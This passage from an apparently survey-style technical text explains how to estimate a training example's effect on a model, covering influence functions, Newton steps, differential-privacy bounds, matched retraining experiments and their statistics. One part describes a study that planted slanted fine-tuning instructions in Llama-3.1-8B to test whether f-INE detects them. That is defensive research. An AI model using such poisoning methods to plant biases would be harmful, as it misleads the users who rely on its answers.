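*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) compares the two methods for logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, where the number of examples $n$ is far larger than the square of the number of parameters $p$. For a single deletion, the typical error in the parameters is of order $p/n^2$ for the Newton step and $p^{3/2}/n^2$ for the influence function, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 parameters, the influence function's error is about ten times as large.

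A Newton step for a group of examples needs a new inverse for every group. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) avoids this by computing the Newton step for each example separately and adding up the results. For a single example, the rescaled influence function is the Newton step. The paper tests the method on logistic regressions that classify images, emails and sounds from features computed beforehand, mostly by pretrained networks. It compares the estimates with models refitted after removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. The rescaled estimates mostly matched the refits, while ordinary influence functions usually predicted too small an effect. The paper also tests single examples by adding a mislabelled picture to the training set, such as a car labelled "truck", and predicting how removing it would change the model's output for that picture. The ordinary estimates were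 again too small, and the rescaled ones were much closer.

These results help explain why influence functions often rank examples well despite misestimating the sizes of their effects. If all the examples have similar leverage, every estimate is too small by about the same factor, so the ranking stays correct. But in a cat-versus-dog classification task, influence functions put even the groups in the wrong order. Even a correct ranking does not show whether any effect is large enough to cross a threshold.

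Researchers in machine unlearning disagree about how many Newton steps it takes to remove an example from a trained model. They usually add random noise to hide the error that remains after these steps. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, one step is unreliable even for removing a single example, but two are enough. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, reply that one step is enough and attribute the discrepancy to a definition of certified removal that suits Gaussian noise poorly. Small errors can build up over successive deletions, and *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that some deletions in a long sequence then need two or three steps, depending on how strict the standard is.

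### What deep networks break

The Newton formula assumes that training ended at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Developers of language models usually stop training after a planned number of steps, without reaching a minimum. The formula also needs the training loss to curve in every direction, because otherwise the Hessian has no inverse. A large network typically has many directions in which its parameters can move without changing the training loss.

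A more basic problem is that a deep network's loss can have many minima. Deng, Tang and Ma (2024) point out in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* that the data then do not determine the parameters, so it is unclear what an influence function should be the derivative of. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove a version of their result that allows for multiple minima, under conditions on the curvature near the Newton step. This version guarantees that the loss on the remaining data has a local minimum close to where the step lands, but retraining could end up at a different minimum.

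Size is also an obstacle, because the Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries. A document of many tokens also contributes a more complicated matrix than $x_i x_i^\top$, so dividing once by $1 - h_i$ no longer corrects for its removal. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that finding one example's exact effect on a multilayer network can be NP-complete in the worst case, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every network, and none can be expected to.

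The formulas still apply to parts of a deep model. If a developer keeps a language model fixed and trains only a logistic classifier on its internal features, one Newton step can estimate how much removing each labelled example would change the classifier. This doesn't measure the effect of the documents the language model was trained on.

A closed formula also exists for an idealized network with infinitely wide layers. At random initialization, such a network is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose outputs on any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Conditioning that distribution on the training data, with or without a given example, gives the predictions for each case, so no network has to be trained. Ye, Borovykh and colleagues report in *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* that the formula accurately estimated influence and memorization for real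 networks, but those networks were trained on small pictures of cars and planes and are very different from language models.

### Ruling necessity out

It is sometimes possible to prove that no single example was necessary without estimating any example's effect. Ridge regression gives a simple case. If every input vector has length at most 1, the deletion formula implies that removing example $i$ changes no prediction by more than

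$$\frac{|e_i|}{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 100$ and a residual of 1, removing the example can change a prediction by at most 0.01. If the prediction is inside its tolerance by more than 0.01, the example cannot have been necessary for it.

Algorithmic stability extends this idea to other training procedures. A procedure is uniformly stable with constant $\beta$ if deleting any one example from any dataset changes the loss on any query by at most $\beta$. If a model's loss on a query is more than $\beta$ below the threshold, then no single training example was necessary for that query. For convex models trained with a penalty, $\beta$ shrinks as the dataset grows. Ordinary training of a large network has no comparably useful constant, but developers can add noise to limit how much any one example affects the model.

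Differential privacy is a limit of this kind. It was designed to stop an observer from telling whether somebody's data were in the training set. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, give the standard definition. A randomized training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $E$ of possible trained models,

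$$\Pr[A(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in E] + \delta$$

The inequality holds in both directions because either dataset can be $D$. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, the two distributions of models are nearly the same.

This becomes a bound on performance in two steps. Let the score lie between 0 and 1, and let $s$ be its average over training runs on the full data. An average score equals the probability that the score exceeds $t$, averaged over all $t$ from 0 to 1. The definition limits how much each of those probabilities can change, so it limits the average in the same way. If $s'$ is the average score without the example, then $s \le e^{\varepsilon} s' + \delta$, and therefore

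$$s' \ge e^{-\varepsilon}(s - \delta)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta$ close to 0 and a score of 0.80, the floor is 0.724. Applying the same argument to the error, $1 - s$, gives another floor:

$$s' \ge 1 - \delta - e^{\varepsilon}(1 - s)$$

Here this floor is 0.779. Both are valid, so the higher one counts. If the threshold is 0.75, the second floor proves that deleting any one example leaves the average score above it, while the first does not. The protection fades quickly as $\varepsilon$ rises:

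| ε | Floor from the score | Floor from the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.724 | 0.779 |
| 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.670 |
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.456 |
| 2 | 0.108 | none |

These floors assume a full-data score of 0.80 and a negligible $\delta$. They apply to averages over training runs, so a particular run could lose more if it were repeated without the example but with the same randomness. The same inequalities hold for the probability of passing a threshold. If 80% of full-data runs pass and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, at least 77.9% of runs would pass with any one example removed.

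### A language model trained with differential privacy

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. At each training step, the optimizer shortens the gradient of any example that exceeds a fixed length, which limits how much one example can contribute. It then adds Gaussian noise to hide most of the remaining contribution. The resulting guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2.0$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$.

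The guarantee covers one training example, here a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several short documents or part of a long one. The privacy analysis compares training on the sequence with training in which its contribution is zero, much like setting its data weight to 0.

At $\varepsilon = 2$, the floor is about 13.5% of the original score. VaultGemma scores 51.78% on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, so the guarantee is only that its average score without any one sequence would be at least 7.0%. Guessing among four answers would score about 25%, so the bound does not rule out that the model needed one particular sequence to do better than chance. On TriviaQA, a trivia test where it scores 11.24%, the floor is 1.5%. To guarantee an ARC-Easy score of at least 50%, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.036, which is about 55 times smaller.

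The guarantee for a whole document can be even weaker. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate example. Removing seven sequences multiplies $\varepsilon$ by seven, to 14, and the floor for ARC-Easy drops below one in a million.

A single sequence among billions is unlikely to matter this much. The bound is so low partly because it has to hold for every possible dataset and example, and partly because a single $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair describes the protection poorly. Gomez and colleagues show the second problem with an image classifier and an attacker who tries to identify its training examples, wrongly flagging 10% of the examples that were not used in training. A full analysis of the training procedure proves that the attacker can identify at most 61% of the training examples, while the $(\varepsilon,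 \delta)$ pair alone gives a limit of 99.95%.

They recommend reporting a single number $\mu$ instead. It means that telling the two datasets apart is at least as hard as telling whether one draw came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or on $\mu$, both with variance 1. The floor is then

$$s' \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(s) - \mu\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If VaultGemma's protection had exactly this Gaussian form, its published pair would correspond to a $\mu$ of about 0.33, and the floor for ARC-Easy would rise from 7% to about 39%. This only illustrates how much the pair can leave out, because Google has not published a $\mu$ for the model.

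Google also tested VaultGemma for memorization by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checking whether it continued with the next 50. The researchers detected no memorization, even when they allowed small differences, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. This is evidence that individual sequences had little effect on what text VaultGemma can reproduce, but the test doesn't measure their effect on benchmark scores.

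The protection reduced performance. Gemma 3 1B, a similarly sized model trained without differential privacy, scores 71.34% on ARC-Easy and 39.75% on TriviaQA. Some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer training recipe, but clipping and noise also make it harder to learn a fact that appears in only a few sequences.

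## Testing necessity by retraining a language model

The exact formulas don't cover deep networks, and a privacy guarantee as loose as VaultGemma's rules out very little, so the remaining option is to retrain the model without the example. But two language models can differ for many reasons besides one missing example, and most of the work in designing a good test is eliminating those other causes.

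### The procedure

When Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, trained GPT-2 small 2,550 times to check influence estimates, they used matched runs that differed in one example. Adapted to test necessity, the procedure is:

1. Choose the examples to delete before computing any influence scores.
2. Fix the query, the performance measure and the threshold.
3. Train a model on the full data, recording its initial parameters and the contents of every minibatch.
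4. Train a second model from the same initial parameters on the same minibatches, but delete the example wherever it appears. Leave the gap empty.
5. Measure both models on the query and subtract.
6. If the claim is about the training procedure and not just one model, repeat steps 3 to 5 with new seeds.

An experimenter who tests only the examples with the highest influence scores may confirm that those mattered, but will not find others that mattered despite low scores. Li and colleagues therefore drew their examples at random before computing any scores.

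Each minibatch held eight sequences, so removing an example left its minibatch with seven. Moving the next sequence up to fill the gap would have changed every later minibatch too, and the measured difference would have included the effect of rearranging the data.

Sharing a seed doesn't guarantee that two runs will match. A graphics processor may add up a long list of numbers in a different order each time, and because it rounds as it goes, the totals can differ in their last digits. Li and colleagues used only deterministic algorithms and switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. Dropout can also spoil a deletion test because, if the smaller minibatch uses fewer random numbers, every later random draw changes. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) avoids this by resetting the random number generators before each small batch.

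A simple check is to train on the full data twice and compare the results. Any difference between the two models is noise the experimenter has failed to remove. X ran this check on part of the training of Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, and all 2,775,208,960 values in the model matched exactly. Two runs that left out the same random 5% of the examples also matched exactly. He used PyTorch on a single graphics processor, and PyTorch's developers don't promise identical results across versions or devices. Both runs of a pair should therefore use the same hardware and software.

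### Choices that change the answer

Many training programs average the loss over the minibatch. Deleting one of eight examples then changes the divisor from 8 to 7, which gives each remaining example 14% more weight in that step. Keeping the divisor at 8, or adding up the losses as X does, removes only the deleted example's contribution. Only these two approaches are the same as setting the example's data weight to 0.

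If no examples remain in a minibatch, X skips that training step. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps running averages of past gradients and shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, so taking the step can change the model even when the current gradient is zero. Taking it would be a different experiment, and X doesn't argue that either one is uniquely correct.

Removing a document is more complicated, because developers often join documents into one long stream of tokens and cut it into sequences of equal length. Cutting a document out of the stream moves the boundaries of every later sequence. Setting the loss on its tokens to 0 keeps the boundaries in place, but the document may still serve as context for later tokens in the same sequence. Replacing it with meaningless filler, also with zero loss, solves both problems. X replaces deleted sequences this way. In four tests on a smaller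 Pythia model, he also removed examples and repacked the rest into full batches. Each time, the final parameters differed from those of the runs with filler, but he didn't test whether the models performed differently.

If the experimenter replaces the example with other text, as Speck and Shepard did with rows and Banaei and colleagues did with documents, the result depends on the replacement. If the original lowers the loss on the query by 0.03 nats and the replacement lowers it by 0.02, the swap changes the loss by only 0.01 nats, assuming the two effects add up. To measure the document's value relative to typical text, the experimenter can average over several random replacements.

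Training length matters more when many examples are removed at once. In a separate experiment on group removal, Li and colleagues deleted up to a quarter of 232,585 blocks of text while keeping the number of passes over the data at three. With eight blocks per minibatch, the largest deletion cut the number of optimizer steps from about 87,000 to about 65,000, so some of the damage could have come from less training. Keeping the number of steps constant would have meant showing the model each remaining block a third more often. Removing one example barely changes the training length, but losing even one step can alter a learning-rate schedule that depends on the total number of steps.

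The second run can restart from any checkpoint saved before the example first appears, as long as the checkpoint includes the optimizer's state, because the two runs are identical until then. In a single pass over the data, a randomly placed example appears halfway through on average, so restarting saves up to half of the second run. With three passes, the saving falls to a sixth. For a large group of scattered examples, there is almost no saving, because one of them will probably appear near the start.

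Restarting from a checkpoint that has already trained on the example shows only whether the model needed to train on it again. Likewise, deleting a prompt-response pair from the fine-tuning data doesn't remove similar text from the pretraining data, so a null result may only mean that the model had learned the material earlier. The experimenter should also search for copies within the same dataset and state whether the test removes one copy or all of them.

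### One pair or many

Training a model deterministically, then repeating the run without the example, gives the example's exact effect on that run, with no need for statistics. But the result applies only to that run, and even there it can be misleading.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied partly trained networks, made a small change to one copy, and trained both with the same data order and all other randomness fixed. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to make the two copies end up in different low-loss regions. The same change had much less effect later in training. Pretrained networks were far more stable, although more pretraining made fine-tuning less stable for some language models.

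Deleting an example also slightly changes the parameters, and early in training this may make the retrained model diverge from the original in ways that have little to do with what the model learned from the example. A useful control is to delete an unrelated example from the same minibatch instead. If that changes the loss on the query just as much, the content of the original example probably didn't matter, even if the model falls below the threshold without it.

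Averaging over seeds removes this kind of accident. If the seeds also change the data order, the example appears at different points in training, which can itself affect the result. *Position* (2026), an essay on studying how models develop during training, argues that data seen later in training has more influence on the final model. It also warns that researchers often confuse methods that reshuffle the data with methods that hold one run fixed. To measure how much a document matters near the end of training, an experimenter should fix its position there and vary everything else.

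### How many pairs

Suppose that the loss difference between the two models in a pair has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across seeds, and that the true average effect is $\delta$. The number of pairs needed to detect it is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$. With $\sigma = 0.01$ nats and $\delta = 0.001$, the test needs about 784 pairs, or 1,568 trainings. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many.

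Sharing the seed within each pair can reduce $\sigma$. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma_1$ and the two runs in a pair have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\sigma^2 = 2\sigma_1^2 (1 - \rho)$$

With $\sigma_1 = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.875$, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.01, as in the example above. Unrelated seeds would give a correlation of 0 and require eight times as many trainings. If early divergence makes the two runs nearly independent, pairing will save few trainings, so $\sigma$ is worth measuring in a small pilot first.

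In real experiments, the measured effect of training data is sometimes consistent across random seeds and sometimes not. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests the effect of training a three-billion-parameter model on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text. Without the brackets, the average benchmark score was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on three seeds. The gain from adding them was steadier, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the difference ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so an experimenter with only one seed could have got the direction of the effect wrong. A single document would usually have a much smaller effect than this whole additional stage of training.

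To measure how often deletion makes a model fail, which the average loss doesn't show, the experimenter can count the pairs in which only one of the two models meets the threshold. Suppose that in 12 of 100 pairs, only the model trained with the example passes, and in 3 pairs, only the model trained without it passes. The example then raises the estimated pass rate by 9 percentage points. If the example made no difference, these 15 pairs would split at least this unevenly about 3.5% of the time.

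### Noise in benchmark scores

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how much benchmark scores vary for reasons unrelated to a model's quality. They trained ten one-billion-parameter models with different initializations and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between these models also tended to vary more between the last few checkpoints of a single run ($R^2$ of 0.82 for initialization and 0.86 for data order). Comparing checkpoints requires no extra training, so the researchers used them to estimate noise for larger models too. The table gives the standard deviation over the last 30 checkpoints of three OLMo 2 models, as a percentage of the average score.

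| Benchmark | 1B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 15.3% | 5.3% | 2.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.4% | 6.3% | 3.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 25.1% | 7.5% | 4.7% |

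These figures are a proxy for seed noise, and neither is the standard deviation of paired differences, but they give an idea of the scale. If a small model scores 60% on ARC Challenge, noise of 2.1% is about 1.3 percentage points. If seeds cause the same variation and one document changes the score by 0.1 points, detecting its effect without pairing would take about 2,500 models trained with the document and 2,500 without it.

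Benchmark results can vary between training runs even when the data order is fixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, even when only the initialization changed. HellaSwag was again among the steadier benchmarks. Error bars based only on the number of test questions can leave out this variation. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the estimated sampling error on a 1,000-question benchmark was ±3.4 percentage points, but the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

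Scores vary less between training runs when they are averaged over many benchmarks. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers trained the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model three times, each time on different data. The average score over ten tasks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, while the score on CommonsenseQA, one of the ten, ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. Separate full runs might have differed more, because these three models shared most of their training. Averaging also dilutes the effect of a document that helps with only one task.

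A finer measure than accuracy often works better. Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with the model's loss on the correct answer, measured in bits per byte of text. For one-billion-parameter models, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the spread in scores between models trained on different data with the noise, from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, though the ratio fell on a few benchmarks. Loss also avoids the randomness of sampling text from the model. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), a study of attribution in reinforcement learning, one attribution score fell from 0.624, clearly above the chance level of 0.5, to 0.526 when the researchers generated new responses from the same checkpoint.

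A change in loss alone can't show whether a training example was necessary for accuracy, but it can help the experimenter choose which examples to put through the more compute-intensive test.

### Testing many examples

Testing several examples takes fewer training runs if the tests share the same full-data models. With 784 seeds and 50 examples, the experimenter needs 784 × 51 = 39,984 runs, instead of the 78,400 needed if each example had its own full-data models.

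However, testing more examples makes false alarms more likely. If none of the 50 examples has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, to 0.1% here, and keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. It remains valid when the tests' errors are correlated because they share full-data models. With the correction, detecting an effect of 0.001 nats with 80% power takes about 1,700 pairs per example instead of 784.

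That may be too strict for a first search. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the examples it selects. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position $k$ where the p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and selects the first $k$ examples. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

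The largest measured effect is usually an overestimate, because the experimenter selected it partly for its random error. Suppose that 50 examples have no effect, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, and the experimenter averages each example's differences over 50 seeds. If the errors are independent, the largest of the 50 averages will typically be about 0.003 nats. Retesting the selected examples with new seeds gives a fairer estimate.

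### When the test finds nothing

A non-significant result doesn't prove that an example was unnecessary. The test may simply have been too small.

Suppose the average loss on the query is 0.002 nats below the threshold. An example is then necessary for keeping the average within the threshold only if deleting it raises the average loss by more than 0.002 nats. The paired differences again have a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, and the measured effect is 0.001 nats.

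| Pairs | 95% confidence interval | Significantly different from 0? | Could the effect exceed 0.002? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.0010 to 0.0030 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 to 0.0016 | Yes | Unlikely |

The smaller experiment finds no significant effect but can't rule out that the example was necessary. The larger one finds a significant effect, but it is too small to make the example necessary for the average.

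The experimenter can make the second argument directly with an equivalence test. The test starts by assuming that the effect is at least as large as a stated margin, and the experimenter needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. For necessity, only harmful deletions matter, so one test is enough, and the margin is the distance to the threshold. Showing that deletion makes no important difference in either direction requires two tests. If the true effect is zero, ruling out a harm of 0.002 nats with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 155 pairs, and ruling out 0.001 nats takes about 620.

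It also helps to decide in advance what will count as inconclusive. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* set a maximum confidence interval width of 0.15 beforehand. On one seed, the whole interval was above chance but its width was 0.152, so the paper recorded the result as inconclusive.

### Telling two distributions apart

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, argue that an average can't capture everything a deletion does. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing another raises it by 1% in a tenth of runs and does nothing in the rest. Both removals raise accuracy by 0.1% on average. A developer who plans to train only once would do better to remove the first example, since the gain is certain. A developer who plans to train 20 models and keep the best would prefer to remove the second, because there is an 88% chance that at least one model gets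 the larger gain.

They propose a measure called f-influence, based on how easily someone could tell from a trained model's result whether the example was in its training data. A decision rule can make two kinds of mistake: concluding that the example was missing when it was present, with probability $\alpha$, or that it was present when it was missing, with probability $\beta$. The f-influence is the curve that gives the lowest possible $\beta$ for each $\alpha$. If the results with and without the example follow two normal distributions with the same spread, a single number describes the whole curve:

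$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

The size of $\mu$ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and its sign gives the direction of the effect. Here $\mu$ describes one example, or one group of examples, in one dataset, while in Gaussian differential privacy the same $\mu$ is a limit for every possible dataset and example.

If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.02 nats across single runs and deleting the example changes the average loss by 0.001 nats, then $\mu$ is 0.05. A test that wrongly reports a deletion in 5% of runs that included the example would correctly report one in only 5.5% of runs that left it out, so one model's loss is almost useless for telling whether the example was there.

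Panda and colleagues argue that one number is usually enough because training consists of many similar steps, whose combined evidence approaches the normal case. But their argument applies only to that combined evidence. A finished model's accuracy doesn't have to follow a normal distribution, and it wouldn't in their example of a rare 1% gain.

Measuring f-influence directly would require training hundreds of models with the example and hundreds without it, so they also designed an algorithm, f-INE, that estimates it from a single training run. At regular checkpoints, f-INE measures how closely the query's gradient aligns with the gradients of two random batches, one that includes the example and one that doesn't. It treats the two sets of measurements as if they came from models trained with and without the example. It also subtracts measurements from an auxiliary model to make the samples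 less dependent on one another. Both models train on the full dataset, so f-INE never measures a model trained without the example. It estimates f-influence, just as an influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect.

The researchers tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. They added instructions with negatively slanted responses to a fine-tuning dataset, 50 about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion. On ten two-choice questions per topic, negative answers rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion compared with a model fine-tuned on the clean data. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the Biden instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities. Relative to their size, f-INE's scores for the whole dataset also varied 64% less than LESS's across three training seeds.

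One of the planted responses was a story about Biden's childhood with only a faint negative slant. LESS scored it 0.04, while f-INE scored it 2.64 and ranked it in the top tenth. The gradient measurements from batches with and without the story had similar averages, so LESS, which compares only averages, missed it. f-INE detected it because one set of measurements had a long tail of high values that the other lacked. f-INE is therefore useful for finding suspicious data. But the comparison with the clean model tested the planted instructions as a group. The researchers didn't retrain without individual ones, so the model might have learned the same slant without the childhood story.

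## How influence functions approximate removal

An influence function predicts the effect of deleting a training example from derivatives at the finished model's parameters, without any retraining.

### From a data weight to a score

Suppose that training finds the parameters with the lowest weighted average loss:

$$J(\theta, w) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \, \ell(z_j; \theta)$$

Let $\hat\theta(w)$ be those parameters, and write $\hat\theta$ for the ordinary model, where every weight is 1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

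$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \nabla \ell(z_j; \hat\theta(w)) = 0$$

This stays true as $w_i$ changes, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $w_i$ is also zero. The weight $w_i$ affects the sum directly, by multiplying the example's own gradient, and indirectly, by moving the parameters. With all weights at 1, the two effects cancel:

$$\frac{1}{n} \nabla \ell(z_i; \hat\theta) + H \frac{d\hat\theta}{dw_i} = 0 \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dw_i} = -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z_i; \hat\theta)$$

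Here $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss. (The Newton-step formulas for logistic regression used the Hessian of the summed loss, which absorbs the $1/n$.) Deletion changes the weight by −1, which reverses the sign. Multiplying by the gradient of the query's loss then turns the change in parameters into a predicted leave-one-out effect:

$$\Delta_i(q) \approx \frac{1}{n} \nabla L(q; \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z_i; \hat\theta)$$

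A positive score again means the example helped. The inverse Hessian gives the most weight to directions in which the training loss is nearly flat, because the parameters can move far along them without raising the loss on the rest of the data much.

The derivation treats the result of training as a single minimum that shifts smoothly. Like the Newton step, it assumes that the Hessian has an inverse and that training reached the minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the derivation still works if the loss has other minima, as long as the loss curves upward in every direction around this one. In that case, the formula predicts how this minimum would shift, not where retraining from scratch would end up.

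For an influence estimate to match exact removal, the rate of change at weight 1 also has to stay the same as the weight falls to 0. In the least-squares case with three points, the rate grew ninefold over that range.

### Damping and curvature

The Hessian of a large network usually has no inverse, and its curvature is negative in some directions if training stopped early. Researchers therefore replace it with the Gauss–Newton matrix:

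$$G = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} J_j^\top H_{y,j} J_j$$

$J_j$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on example $j$ with respect to the parameters, and $H_{y,j}$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The matrix keeps the curvature of the loss and discards the curvature of the network itself, as if the outputs were a linear function of the parameters. For the usual language-modelling loss, its curvature is never negative, but it can still be zero. Adding a damping constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal solves that problem:

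$$\Delta_i(q) \approx \frac{1}{n} \nabla L(q; \hat\theta)^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla \ell(z_i; \hat\theta)$$

In a direction with curvature $c$, the damped inverse multiplies the gradient by $1/(c + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the factor is 0.99 instead of 1 for a curvature of 1, and 99 instead of 10,000 for a curvature of 0.0001. Damping therefore changes the score most in the flattest directions. If $\lambda$ is very large, curvature no longer matters and the score is proportional to the dot product of the two gradients.

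Koh and Liang avoided building the matrix. Their methods use repeated products with the Hessian to multiply its inverse by one gradient at a time. Doing this for the query's gradient saves work, because the result can be compared with every training gradient by a dot product. One of their two methods, LiSSA, uses small random batches and seemed more accurate than the other, conjugate gradients. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traced the difference to the software, which used a different damping constant for each method.

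For language models, the usual choice is an approximation called EK-FAC. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, explain how it works. It treats each linear layer separately and approximates the layer's curvature by combining two small matrices:

$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S$$

$A$ is the average of $aa^\top$, where $a$ is the layer's input, and $S$ is the same average for the gradients at the layer's output. The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the entire other matrix. A layer of GPT-2 small with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 5.6 trillion entries, while the two factors together have about 10 million.

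This factored form, K-FAC, assumes that a layer's inputs and output gradients vary independently. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one by averaging the squared size of the gradients in that direction. It still ignores interactions between layers and between the directions within a layer. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that fitting EK-FAC to more data doesn't remove these errors. EK-FAC also covers only linear and convolutional layers.

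*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied the damped Gauss–Newton approach, with EK-FAC, to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

### Smaller gradients

The formula also needs the gradient of every training example. Heo and colleagues calculate that one gradient of an eight-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes in half precision, so storing a million of them would take 16 petabytes. Recomputing the gradients for each new set of queries is slow.

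TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter vector. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, and the shorter vectors also make the curvature matrix smaller. TRAK then averages the scores over several models trained on random subsets of the data, which reduces the effect of randomness in training. The random matrix is very large, so LoGRA uses two smaller ones for each layer, one to shorten the input side of the layer's gradient and one to shorten the output side.

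Longer projected gradients give better estimates but take more space to store. If LoGRA reduces each dimension of the GPT-2 layer above to a quarter of its size, the projected gradient still has 147,456 entries, and the curvature matrix for that one layer takes more than 80 GB. LoRIF, the method of Li and colleagues, approximates each projected gradient as the product of two vectors, which for this layer takes 960 numbers per example instead of 147,456. LoRIF also keeps only the strongest directions of the curvature matrix, so it never builds the full matrix.

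In a test with about 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, LoGRA took 211 seconds and LoRIF took 7. LoGRA spent 96% of that time loading gradients. Li and colleagues also found that, with the same amount of storage, a long projection stored approximately gave better estimates than a short one stored precisely.

Heo and colleagues compress further by keeping the most important directions and recording only the sign of each coordinate, plus one scale per layer. On OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, their method used less than 16 KB per example and was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much storage. That test measured agreement with uncompressed EK-FAC scores, so it shows how much the compression loses but not how well the scores predict retraining. They tested the prediction of retraining on the much smaller GPT-2.

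TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses no curvature at all. It adds up gradient dot products over checkpoints $\theta_k$ saved during training, each multiplied by the learning rate $\eta_k$:

$$\sum_k \eta_k \, \nabla L(q; \theta_k)^\top \nabla \ell(z_i; \theta_k)$$

Each term estimates how much one training step on the example would have lowered the loss on the query at that moment. The sum doesn't account for how later steps changed that improvement. In Speck and Shepard's experiments, for instance, the benefit of training on a passage about an invented person had faded by the end of training. A simpler score, gradient similarity, uses one dot product at the final checkpoint.

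| Method | What it discards |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Interactions between layers, and between the factored directions within a layer |
| TRAK | Whatever the random projection loses from each gradient |
| LoGRA | What its projections lose, and interactions between layers |
| LoRIF | The same as LoGRA, plus the weaker components of each gradient and of the curvature |
| TracIn | All curvature, and the effect of later training steps |

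### Five sources of error

In 2021, Basu and colleagues reported that influence functions for neural networks often failed to predict the effect of retraining, and called them "fragile". As Bae and colleagues recount, the accuracy depended on the network's width and depth, the weight decay, the method of inverting the Hessian and the choice of query. Bae and colleagues then tried to find out where the error came from. They connected true retraining to the influence estimate through a chain of intermediate procedures, each of which adds one approximation, and measured the distance at every link:

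- **Warm-start gap:** the difference between retraining without the example from the original starting parameters and continuing from the finished model without it.
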